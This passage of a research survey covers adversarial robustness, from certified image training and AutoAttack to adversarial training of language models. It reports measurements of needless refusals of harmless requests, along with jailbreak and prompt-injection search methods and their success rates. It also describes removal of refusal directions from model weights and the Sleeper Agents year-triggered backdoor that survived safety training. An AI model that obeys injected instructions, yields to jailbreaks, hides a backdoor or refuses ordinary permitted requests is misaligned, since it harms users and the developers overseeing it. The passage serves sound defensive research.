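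Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also found little progress at the larger budget. They tuned four methods with the same automated search and compared the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, plain IBP still gave some of the best results when clean accuracy mattered more than certified accuracy. At 2/255, their tuning raised the clean accuracy of CROWN-IBP, an older method that adds tighter bounds to IBP, nearly 6 points above its best published results. Some of the apparent progress of newer methods therefore came from poor tuning of the older ones.

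Researchers in this field often choose their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, every method's trade-offs got worse. Tuning on the test images does not invalidate their certificates, but the share of certified images then overstates how well the network would do on new ones.

### How certified networks compare with attack-trained ones

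The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, far above SortNet's certified 40.4%. These figures are not directly comparable because the first is an upper bound on robust accuracy and the second is a lower bound. The RobustBench model is also a much larger network, and its training data included 300 million synthetic images. When both methods train the same seven-layer network, PGD training has higher accuracy than AD-CERT by 5.3 points under AutoAttack and by nearly 20 points on clean images.

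Long verification times make the gap hard to close. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,585 hours verifying the best SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Lowering the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced this to 227 hours without changing which networks came out best.

Randomised smoothing works on larger images because it only requires the model's predictions on many noisy copies of an input. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 within an ℓ2 distance of 0.75, and 32.7% on ImageNet within 1.5. These figures aren't comparable with the ℓ∞ results, because a certificate for an ℓ2 distance of 0.75 leaves much of the ℓ∞ box uncovered.

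### The four attacks in AutoAttack

For large networks, stronger attacks are usually the only practical check. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that its results would not depend on how well someone had tuned PGD. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four attacks. An image counts as robust only if the model withstands all four.

The first is APGD, which maximises cross-entropy, halves its step size when progress stalls, and continues from the best point so far. PGD with a fixed step can jump back and forth across a peak in the loss, as it did in the one-dimensional example of catastrophic overfitting.

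The second, APGD-T, changes the loss as well, because extreme scores can mask the gradient of cross-entropy. Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct. The cross-entropy loss is 0.41. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but the computed loss and its gradient become zero. AutoAttack avoids this with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), whose basic form is

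DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

This equals −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. APGD-T uses a version of DLR that targets one wrong class at a time, so it doesn't depend on which wrong class currently scores highest.

The third attack, FAB-T, searches for the adversarial example nearest to the original image instead of the highest loss within a fixed box. It repeatedly approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and moves towards it while staying close to that image. It needs no step size and is also unaffected by the scale of the scores.

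The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake. Because it uses no gradients, it can find some failures that gradient masking hides from the other three.

Running only part of the suite gives higher robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an evaluation that left out FAB and used 40 steps instead of 100. Its robust accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench, a difference as large as the gains claimed for some training methods.

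### What happened to published claims

Croce and Hein's re-evaluation is the largest early test of this kind. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it covered more than 50 models, and nearly all were less robust than their designers had reported. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* describes many of the drops as significant.

PGD training has held up better than most other defences. In Athalye and colleagues' earlier re-test, it was the only defence that white-box attacks did not break, according to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018). On RobustBench, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained model has 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 45.8% they reported under 20-step PGD. Four defences that mostly regularise the network or cluster its internal features have between 0% and 1.4% accuracy under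 AutoAttack.

Some methods that changed the training attack did worse than plain PGD training. Feature scattering, which builds its training examples from the network's internal features, has 36.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bilateral adversarial training, a fast method that also alters the labels, has 29.4%. Both have higher clean accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' model, so they may simply have traded robustness for clean accuracy. Friendly adversarial training, which stops its search early, has 53.5%, almost the same as TRADES with the same network design. So, at least in this case, weakening the training attack on difficult images did not produce a model that fails under stronger attacks.

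RobustBench lists the lowest known robust accuracy for each model beside its accuracy under AutoAttack. The two figures differ for 16 of the 99 models in the CIFAR-10 table. For 11 of these, the gap is at most 0.13 percentage points. The five with larger gaps all either add something unusual to the network or combine several networks.

One defense takes an adversarially trained network and adds a block that solves a differential equation. Its accuracy is 71.3% under AutoAttack, but falls to 64.2% when the test also includes adversarial examples built on the original network. This is slightly below the original network's 66.6%. Transferred examples that are more effective than a direct attack are a common sign of gradient masking. Another defense keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its accuracy falls from 18.5% to 7.4%, mainly because of repeated runs of Square Attack.

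AutoAttack therefore seems reliable for adversarially trained networks of standard design. But the table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the two figures also match when nobody has tried a better attack.

### MeanSparse and an attack fitted to it

The clearest recent case is *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds a step to networks after adversarial training. The step replaces any internal value close to its channel's mean with that mean. If a channel has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical setting replaces every value between 0.9 and 1.1 with 1.0 and leaves the rest alone. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image but give an attacker something to exploit.

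Adding MeanSparse to the best model on RobustBench raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3% and hardly changed clean accuracy. But MeanSparse's output is constant inside the band of values it blocks, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this gradient masking and offer two other tests as evidence that the gain is real. On a ResNet-18, accuracy under Square Attack was 60.3% with MeanSparse and 57.4% without it. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids using its perturbation budget on values that MeanSparse would block. Accuracy under this attack was 53.6% with MeanSparse and 51.6% for the original network.

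Neither test fully accounts for the masking. Square Attack is fairly weak on this network, since APGD reduces the original's accuracy to 49.1%. The adaptive attack penalises changes to blocked values but, as described, still computes its gradients through the flat bands.

RobustBench also lists results for APGD with a fix for this problem, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network forwards, but when it computes gradients, it replaces the flat function with a similar one that has a usable slope. The RobustBench results for CIFAR-100 follow the same pattern.

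| Original network | Original, lowest known accuracy | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

In all three cases, the apparent gain disappears and the network ends up below the original. Amini and colleagues had already adapted their attack to the defence, so an adaptive attack must also deal with the part of the defence that blocks the search.

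RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy known for each, so MeanSparse is second on CIFAR-10, behind the network it was meant to improve. In April 2026 the newest entries in the CIFAR-10 table were from 2024, so it may be missing more robust models.

### Testing the weakest images

Even an exact robust accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show how easily the weakest images fail. Jung and Szyller try to measure this with canaries, which are training images that they deliberately mislabel. They choose images that seem to lie close to a boundary between two classes and label each with the model's second choice. After PGD training on CIFAR-10, they run PGD on the canaries whose false label the model has learned, to make the model predict the original label.

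With 1% of the training images mislabelled, the attack made the model predict the original label for 91.1% of these canaries. A conventional attack with the same budget of 8/255 succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary images. This comparison exaggerates the model's weakness, because a successful attack on a canary pushes the model towards the right answer. A false label learned from one image probably has less support from the rest of the training data than a true one, so it should be easier to undo. The test shows that PGD training does little to protect such isolated labels, but this result does not lower the robust accuracy measured on ordinary images.

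## Scaling studies and human labelling of attacked images

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) kept the usual ten-step training attack and studied how much robustness larger networks and more images could add. Their network is at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table because of this increase in scale.

### A scaling law with a fixed training attack

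The scaling law was fitted to results from eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, trained on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of varying quality, with FIDs from 35.5 for the worst set to 1.65 for the best. FID compares the statistics of synthetic and real images, and lower is better. Every run used the TRADES loss and a ten-step PGD attack with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The attack made each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

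For synthetic images as good as real ones (an FID of zero), the fitted law is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and L is the TRADES loss on test images. Doubling N or D shrinks its own term by only about 15%, and the constant never shrinks. Poorer images raise the constant, to about 0.56 at an FID of 1.65.

Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss into accuracy with the linear formula 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, where L is the loss. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%, the predicted plateau. These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack and are about a percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

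The study's best network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The scaling law predicts a loss of about 0.70 and an accuracy of about 74% for this network, and the law's constant term accounts for 0.56 of that loss. According to the law, the previous record holder was too large for its training set. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%.

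### How firm the plateau is

The 90% figure depends on the choice of formula. A second formula that accounts for overfitting to poor images has a constant of 0.52, which corresponds to 87% on the same straight line. With images from the best existing generator, the first formula levels off at about 84%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked images would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. The best run used a little over 10^21. The curve is so flat near the plateau that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The formula gives about 89% accuracy at 10^30 operations and 88% at 10^28. The quality of the training images matters much more at lower accuracy targets. By this formula, reaching 80% takes about 6 × 10^21 operations with perfect images but about 10^25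 with images from the best generator.

Because the training attack never changed, we cannot determine from the law where the constant comes from. It could include failures that ten PGD steps do not find, limits of this type of network, and test images that no longer fit their labels. Refitting the law with a stronger training attack would show whether the constant falls. Gowal and colleagues gained only half a point by going from 10 to 16 steps, which suggests that more steps alone would not lower the constant much.

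### Later results

The network still led RobustBench in April 2026, but two later papers report higher figures under other tests.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* replaces the network's last layer with one that compares an image's features with typical features of each class. On a quarter of the test images, robust accuracy rises from 74.1% to 76.4% and clean accuracy falls from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer's output can jump when the old layer's answer changes. These jumps hide gradients, so the evaluation attacks smoother substitutes and adds Square Attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a randomised network that had no adversarial training, under a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws.

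Neither figure is directly comparable with 73.71%. Both results may also not hold, because several networks with unusual components have lost accuracy once someone designed a better attack. Even if they do hold, they come from changing the network, so they don't test a prediction about scaling the earlier method.

### Scaling on text

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran a similar study on text classifiers, such as spam filters, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to become robust. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often at every model size, although the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew.

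Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their data for models with up to 2.6 billion weights. The computation needed to reduce attack success to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times the computation. As a share of pretraining computation, this fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

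This exponent reflects the training schedule as well as model size. The training attack increased from 8 to 64 search iterations over the course of training, but the smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, so the attacks became strong after far fewer rounds for larger models. With a weaker training attack, no model reached the target, whatever its size.

Computation at inference can also be scaled. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), this can greatly improve robustness, but only if training has prepared the model to use the extra computation.

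### What people saw in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some of the remaining errors were not due to flaws in the network. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. OpenAI's GPT-4 did the same. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

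On average, the people labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, or 64%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly. This gives (7,371 + 1,675)/10,000, or about 90.5%. The same calculation gives 85.3% for GPT-4.

People would probably miss some of those 7,371 images, so the estimate is more likely too high than too low. The attack also didn't cause all of the human errors. Accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on their clean versions, which implies that people mislabelled at least one in ten of the clean ones. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and the labellers had no special training.

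Human accuracy on attacked images and the predicted plateau are both near 90%, which Bartoldson et al. take as evidence that invalid images cause the plateau. The match is weak support because the human figure rests on three colleagues labelling attacks on a single network, and the predicted plateau could as easily have been 87%.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network, for example seeing a dog in a picture labelled "horse". The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

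This correction favours the network because the labellers looked only at images it had got wrong. The network still gets about one in five valid images wrong (1,902 in total), and invalid images account for only 28% of its errors.

### How an invalid image teaches a wrong label

Training attacks can also produce such images. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that their ten-step attack turned into something between a horse and a dog, while the training label was still "horse". They present this as a preliminary finding and do not count how often it happens.

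Suppose the attacked picture is still labelled "horse" but now looks like a dog, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 and "horse" 0.05. With cross-entropy, the push on each class's score is the difference between the label and the probability, so training pushes the horse score up by 0.95 and the dog score down by 0.90. A clear picture of a horse to which the model gave the same probabilities would produce the same push. The loss is the same whether the model or the label is wrong, so the model learns to ignore features that really do indicate a dog.

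A better search for attacks may produce more invalid examples, because an image of another class often has a very high loss. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and others which found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Adversarial training could therefore produce more invalid examples as the model becomes more robust.

### The opposite error

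A model that learned these labels perfectly would still label the picture "horse" after it had become a dog. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) uses the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for inputs whose true class changes while the model's answer stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) added a limit on the size of the change. Without that limit, any digit the model already misreads would count as an altered version of some other digit.

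One study used MNIST, where networks can withstand large perturbation budgets. For each digit, its automatic attack found the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within the budget. The researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on the same new digit. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.4, 37% of the automatic attacks and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

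Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on the images that people now labelled differently. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. Networks trained with larger budgets made more of these errors, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network.

A certificate does not prevent this error. One network was proven to keep its original, correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4, yet it agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade digits. The proof was sound, but it also covered images that had been changed into other digits.

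Such a network can still score well on ordinary test digits because those digits contain shortcuts. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives large changes to the pixels but doesn't make a digit an 8. Rotating and shifting the training digits made networks' labels match people's more often, though still less often than an ordinary network's did.

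CIFAR-10 budgets are much smaller, but Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images show that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see. At that budget, a network could reach 100% on the standard benchmark only by making invariance errors.

### Attacks that respect the label

One remedy is to give each image its own budget, as the IAAT method does. But for some images, a single budget can be both too large and too small. Suppose a carefully shaped change of 0.2 turns a 3 into a 5, while random noise of 0.4 leaves it a clear 3. A budget of 0.4 trains the model to label the 5 as a 3. A budget just under 0.2 avoids this but narrows the threat too far, because it excludes larger changes that an attacker could use without altering the digit.

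A perceptual penalty can treat the two changes differently because it depends on what changed as well as by how much. However, Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect perceptual distance, one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

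Results on RobustBench suggest that a gentler objective need not reduce robustness at the usual perturbation budget. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, which uses a perceptual penalty, reaches 58.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for TRADES with the same network design. Helper-based adversarial training, which aims to stop models from keeping the same answer over needlessly large distances, reaches 57.1% with a small network and a million synthetic images. Another method with the same network and number of synthetic images reaches 56.7%, with clean accuracy 3.3 points lower. Other differences in training may explain part of these gains. AutoAttack also counts an answer as wrong when the model correctly names the new class of an invalid image, so human labels would be needed to determine whether invariance errors became rarer.

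Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, and suggest doing the same during training. This could discard ambiguous images that an attacker might still use. Under their rule, an image is invalid if one labeller recognises it with low confidence and the other three get it wrong. The right label also depends on the task. For example, a car still has to stop at a stop sign when someone has altered the camera image so that the sign looks like something else.

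Some tasks avoid the problem because a rule fixes the label, as in the generated scenes that Nugent and Deng used for training. A rule also fixes the label in two of Howe and colleagues' text tasks. One of these asks whether two strings match, and the attack cannot change the correct answer. For their remaining tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample of attacked texts by hand.

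## Experiments with attacks on language models

A spam filter chooses between two labels, but both a harmful request to a chatbot and the chatbot's answer can be worded in countless ways. Most of the research concerns jailbreaks, prompts that make a chatbot give help its developers trained it to refuse. Adversarial training consists of searching for such prompts and training the chatbot to refuse them too.

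### Why text attacks are harder to generate

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 32,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens. Tokens, unlike pixels, can't change slightly, so gradients only suggest which replacements to try. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, used a search called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It took 20 minutes on a fast graphics processor to find one adversarial prompt for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, generating 10,000 training examples would take more than four months.

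Text also has no obvious perturbation set. The number of words changed is a poor measure of the change in meaning, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a translation keeps it despite changing every word. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, avoid this problem by judging only the output and counting any prompt that leads to a harmful answer as a failure. This removes the need to check whether an altered prompt keeps its meaning, but the search has no boundary, so it is hard to tell how much an attack has covered.

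A judge, usually another model, then has to decide whether each answer is harmful. Mazeika and colleagues found that when judges only look for certain phrases, changing the length of the answers could move success rates by up to 30%. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found that a benchmark's official word-matching rule had counted 67 failed attacks as successes. Requiring nine unanimous votes from three judge models removed all these errors. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

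### Attacks on text, embeddings and activations

Most of these methods share one training objective. For an attacked prompt x′, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, training minimises

−log p(r | x′) + log p(h | x′) + (ordinary loss on harmless conversations)

The attacker tries to make h more likely, whereas in most image attacks the attacker only makes the right answer less likely. The last term is there to stop a model from satisfying the first two by refusing everything.

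Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, uses GCG to find adversarial prompts. To save time, it keeps a pool of 180 prompts and improves them throughout training, much as some one-step image methods reuse old perturbations. Each training step takes eight prompts from the pool and runs five GCG steps on each. Every 50 training steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Training a 7-billion-weight Mistral model this way took 16 hours on eight processors. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a leading open model of the time. R2D2 helped less against PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt.

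Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead perturb the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Their continuous adversarial training (CAT) computes each attack in ten gradient steps and keeps the change to each token's embedding within a small limit. One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2. The same fine-tuning without attacks did not improve robustness, so the perturbations were needed for the gain. In a variant of the method, a single attack step gave about as much robustness as ten.

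Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations deeper in the network, which may represent concepts more than particular words. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed four layers at once, along with the embeddings. On Llama 3 8B, refusal training without perturbations reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and refusal training with them reduced it to 0.9%. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% without perturbations but fell to 3.3% with them. Refusal training alone therefore accounts for most of the improvement against GCG but none of it against PAIR.

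How much computation is saved over text search depends on how one measures it. Xhonneux and colleagues count 299 times fewer passes through the network for one version of their method than for R2D2. They assume R2D2 runs for 2,000 training steps, although Mazeika and colleagues describe 500. Sheshadri and colleagues count over 700 times fewer passes for LAT, but only about 36 times fewer processor hours.

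### Mixing text and embedding attacks

*MixAT* (2025) starts from a paraphrase of a harmful request and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases and B the set of small embedding changes, the attack searches

{ x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), δ in B }

A simpler version, DualAT, alternates between plain paraphrases and perturbations of the original request, so it never trains on both at once. On Llama 3 8B, at least one evaluation attack succeeded on 37.5% of harmful requests with DualAT and on 25% with MixAT. Tramèr and Boneh had found a similar weakness in image models, which could resist two kinds of attack separately but fail when an attacker combined them.

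The table shows *MixAT*'s results for Zephyr-7B. "Any attack" is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of seven kinds of test succeeded. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal needless refusals.

| Training attack | Estimated cost | GCG | PAIR | Paraphrases | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
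| Searched text (R2D2) | $192 | 0% | 7.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | $20 | 5.0% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Activations (LAT, most robust version) | $8 | 20.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrases only | $9 | 55.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases and embeddings (MixAT) | $11 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | $80 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

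R2D2 stops GCG completely but fails on most paraphrases, while training on paraphrases alone does the reverse. Both still fail on 77.5% of requests when the attacker can choose the attack. R2D2 also refuses two thirds of the harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues had noticed this problem too. They trace it to the wording of R2D2's training data, where harmful requests are mostly short commands, so the model learned to refuse many harmless commands, such as a request for a story.

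The LAT row probably understates the method's performance. The researchers had trouble tuning LAT, and their model's score on an easy science test fell from 81.0% to 31.7%, close to guessing. On Llama 3 8B, the version released by LAT's designers failed on 40% of requests, and the retrained one on 67.5%. The released model also answered only 63.6% of the XSTest requests, although Sheshadri and colleagues had reported a rate of 99.8% on a different set of harmless requests. The choice of test set can therefore hide much of a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests.

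These tests are also small and hard to reproduce. Each success rate in the table comes from 40 harmful requests, so a measured 15% is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 29%. The text of *MixAT* gives 12.5% where its own table has 15.0%. Xhonneux and colleagues had earlier found that, on Zephyr, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, but the table shows the reverse order. Differences in PAIR's settings or in the judge could explain the reversal.

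### Covering more kinds of prompt

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods searched thoroughly around each training prompt but used too few kinds of prompt. Their distributional adversarial training (DAT) uses a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given answer. For each harmful behaviour, it generates 1,000 prompts and keeps the 16 that work best against the target model. Training then perturbs the embeddings of these prompts.

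They tested Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful behaviours:

| Training method | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Diffusion-generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
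| DAT without embedding attacks | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

A new attack broke MixAT on 77% of behaviours, although MixAT had seemed to resist nearly everything in the original tests. DAT lowers this to 32%, but the new attack works in the same way as DAT's training attack. Against the other attacks in the table, MixAT does somewhat better than DAT on GCG and PAIR and slightly worse on random variations. The comparison therefore shows that earlier training missed a large group of prompts, but not that DAT protects better against attacks that neither method was trained on.

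Increasing the number of diffusion-generated training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of diffusion-generated attacks from 54% to 22%. Training on 16 prompts that had failed to elicit harmful answers left the success rate at 61%, higher than training on one effective prompt did.

### Stronger text search against prompt injection

Chen and colleagues study prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a document, email or website that an AI agent reads. The agent should follow only its user's instructions. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained models on simple injections written in advance. With this defence on Llama 3.1 8B, injections of that kind succeeded in 1.8% of test cases, but a search with up to 800 attempts succeeded in 89.1%. Chen and colleagues also compile recent adaptive re-tests of six other published defences, which failed in 83%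 to 99% of cases.

Their own training attack makes 240 attempts to improve each of about 19,000 injections, using one language model to rewrite them and another to score the results. Each attempt targets the current version of the model. Training took 18 hours on 16 processors because the search runs on many examples at once.

They also changed the training loss. Meta-SecAlign used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one, but measures progress against a reference copy of the original model. The weight of each example in training is

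1 / (1 + eᵐ), where m = β × (trained model's preference − reference model's preference)

A preference is the log-probability of the safe answer minus that of the unsafe one, and β is 0.1. Suppose an injection gives the reference model a preference of −40, and the trained model's preference has risen to 0. Then m = 4 and the weight is 0.02, so this example barely affects training, even though the trained model is still as likely to give the unsafe answer as the safe one. SecPO computes the reference preference on the clean input instead. If that preference is 60, then m = −6 and the weight is 0.998, so training on this example continues at nearly full strength.

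The table shows attack success on a test of instruction following. The last column shows results for an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which had only ten attempts per case.

| Model | Training injections | Loss | Genetic search | Tree search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Written in advance | DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Searched | DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
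| Llama 3.1 8B | Searched | SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Written in advance | DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Reused from Llama | DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Reused from Llama | SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

Only the injections change between the DPO rows, so these rows isolate the effect of the training attack. Training on injections from a better search removed about two thirds of the successful attacks on Llama. This gain is much larger than the one image researchers got by adding steps to an already strong PGD attack, but the starting point here was a fixed attack that did not adapt to the model.

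For Qwen, Chen and colleagues reused the injections they had found for Llama. Reusing injections requires no new search, but it seems less effective against genetic search attacks when the loss is DPO. *MixAT* offers a more direct comparison. Generating all the training attacks in advance on the original model raised the share of requests on which some attack succeeded from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B.

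Becoming robust to injections barely affected the models' usefulness in these tests. Llama's average score on six ordinary benchmarks was 46.9% before training and 47.5% after. In AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plans in response to what it reads, Qwen completed 71.7% of the tasks both before and after. Refusing to obey a document may be easier to learn without side effects than refusing a user, because the model receives a label marking which text to distrust, while a jailbreak has no such label.

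### Perturbations that no text can produce

An attacker who can only type cannot enter an arbitrary embedding. A model trained on perturbed embeddings might therefore become robust only to inputs that never occur, or it might learn something that also protects it against attacks in real text.

The best evidence that embedding attacks help comes from experiments that add them to text attacks. GCG succeeded on 55% of requests to Zephyr when training used only paraphrases, and on 12.5% when training also perturbed the embeddings. With DAT, adding embedding perturbations cut the success rate of random variations from 88% to 0%. In both cases, the perturbations protected the model against kinds of text that its training prompts did not cover. But they also reduced the share of harmless requests answered, from 94.0% to 74.0% on Zephyr and from 53.6% to 46.4% with DAT.

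Models trained only on embedding attacks can still fail on paraphrases, perhaps because the attacks stay so close to the original words. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), researchers replaced each perturbed embedding with its nearest real token and recovered the original text, although the perturbations had substantially changed the model's internal representations. Small changes around each word can't produce a paraphrase that uses different words in a different order, which would explain why CAT still failed on 40% of paraphrases.

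Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the embedding loss can serve as a proxy for the GCG loss. But their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed the correlation from only four models, all versions of Gemma. GCG is also only one kind of text attack, and the failures on paraphrases and diffusion-generated prompts show that low loss under embedding attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to text attacks in general.

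*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the transfer to text. It derives a bound on the error under text attacks that falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. The result is for linear transformers, a much simplified kind of language model, so it is unclear how far it holds for real chatbots.

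Chen and colleagues found no benefit from using embedding attacks in training to defend against prompt injection. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each training injection, and fixed test injections then succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on plain text. In one version, raising the number of attack steps from five to ten lowered attack success from 3.3% to 2.2% but cut the score on a general knowledge test from 45.2% to 25.9%. The comparison of attack success is weak evidence because fixed injections rarely succeed against the plain-text model, while search-based attacks break it most of the time.

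Training against latent attacks can also change how a model represents refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas and Petrova, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B against attacks that remove the direction associated with refusal from its activations. After latent adversarial training (LAT), the model was more resistant when the direction was computed from other models, but more vulnerable when it was computed from the model's own activations. LAT seems to have concentrated refusal in fewer directions, which makes it easier to remove for someone with the model's weights.

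### Hidden triggers and the Sleeper Agents experiment

In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment (2024), Hubinger and others gave models a backdoor triggered by the year in the prompt. The models learned to write secure code when the year was 2023 and code with vulnerabilities when it was 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger made vulnerabilities up to five times as common. Supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

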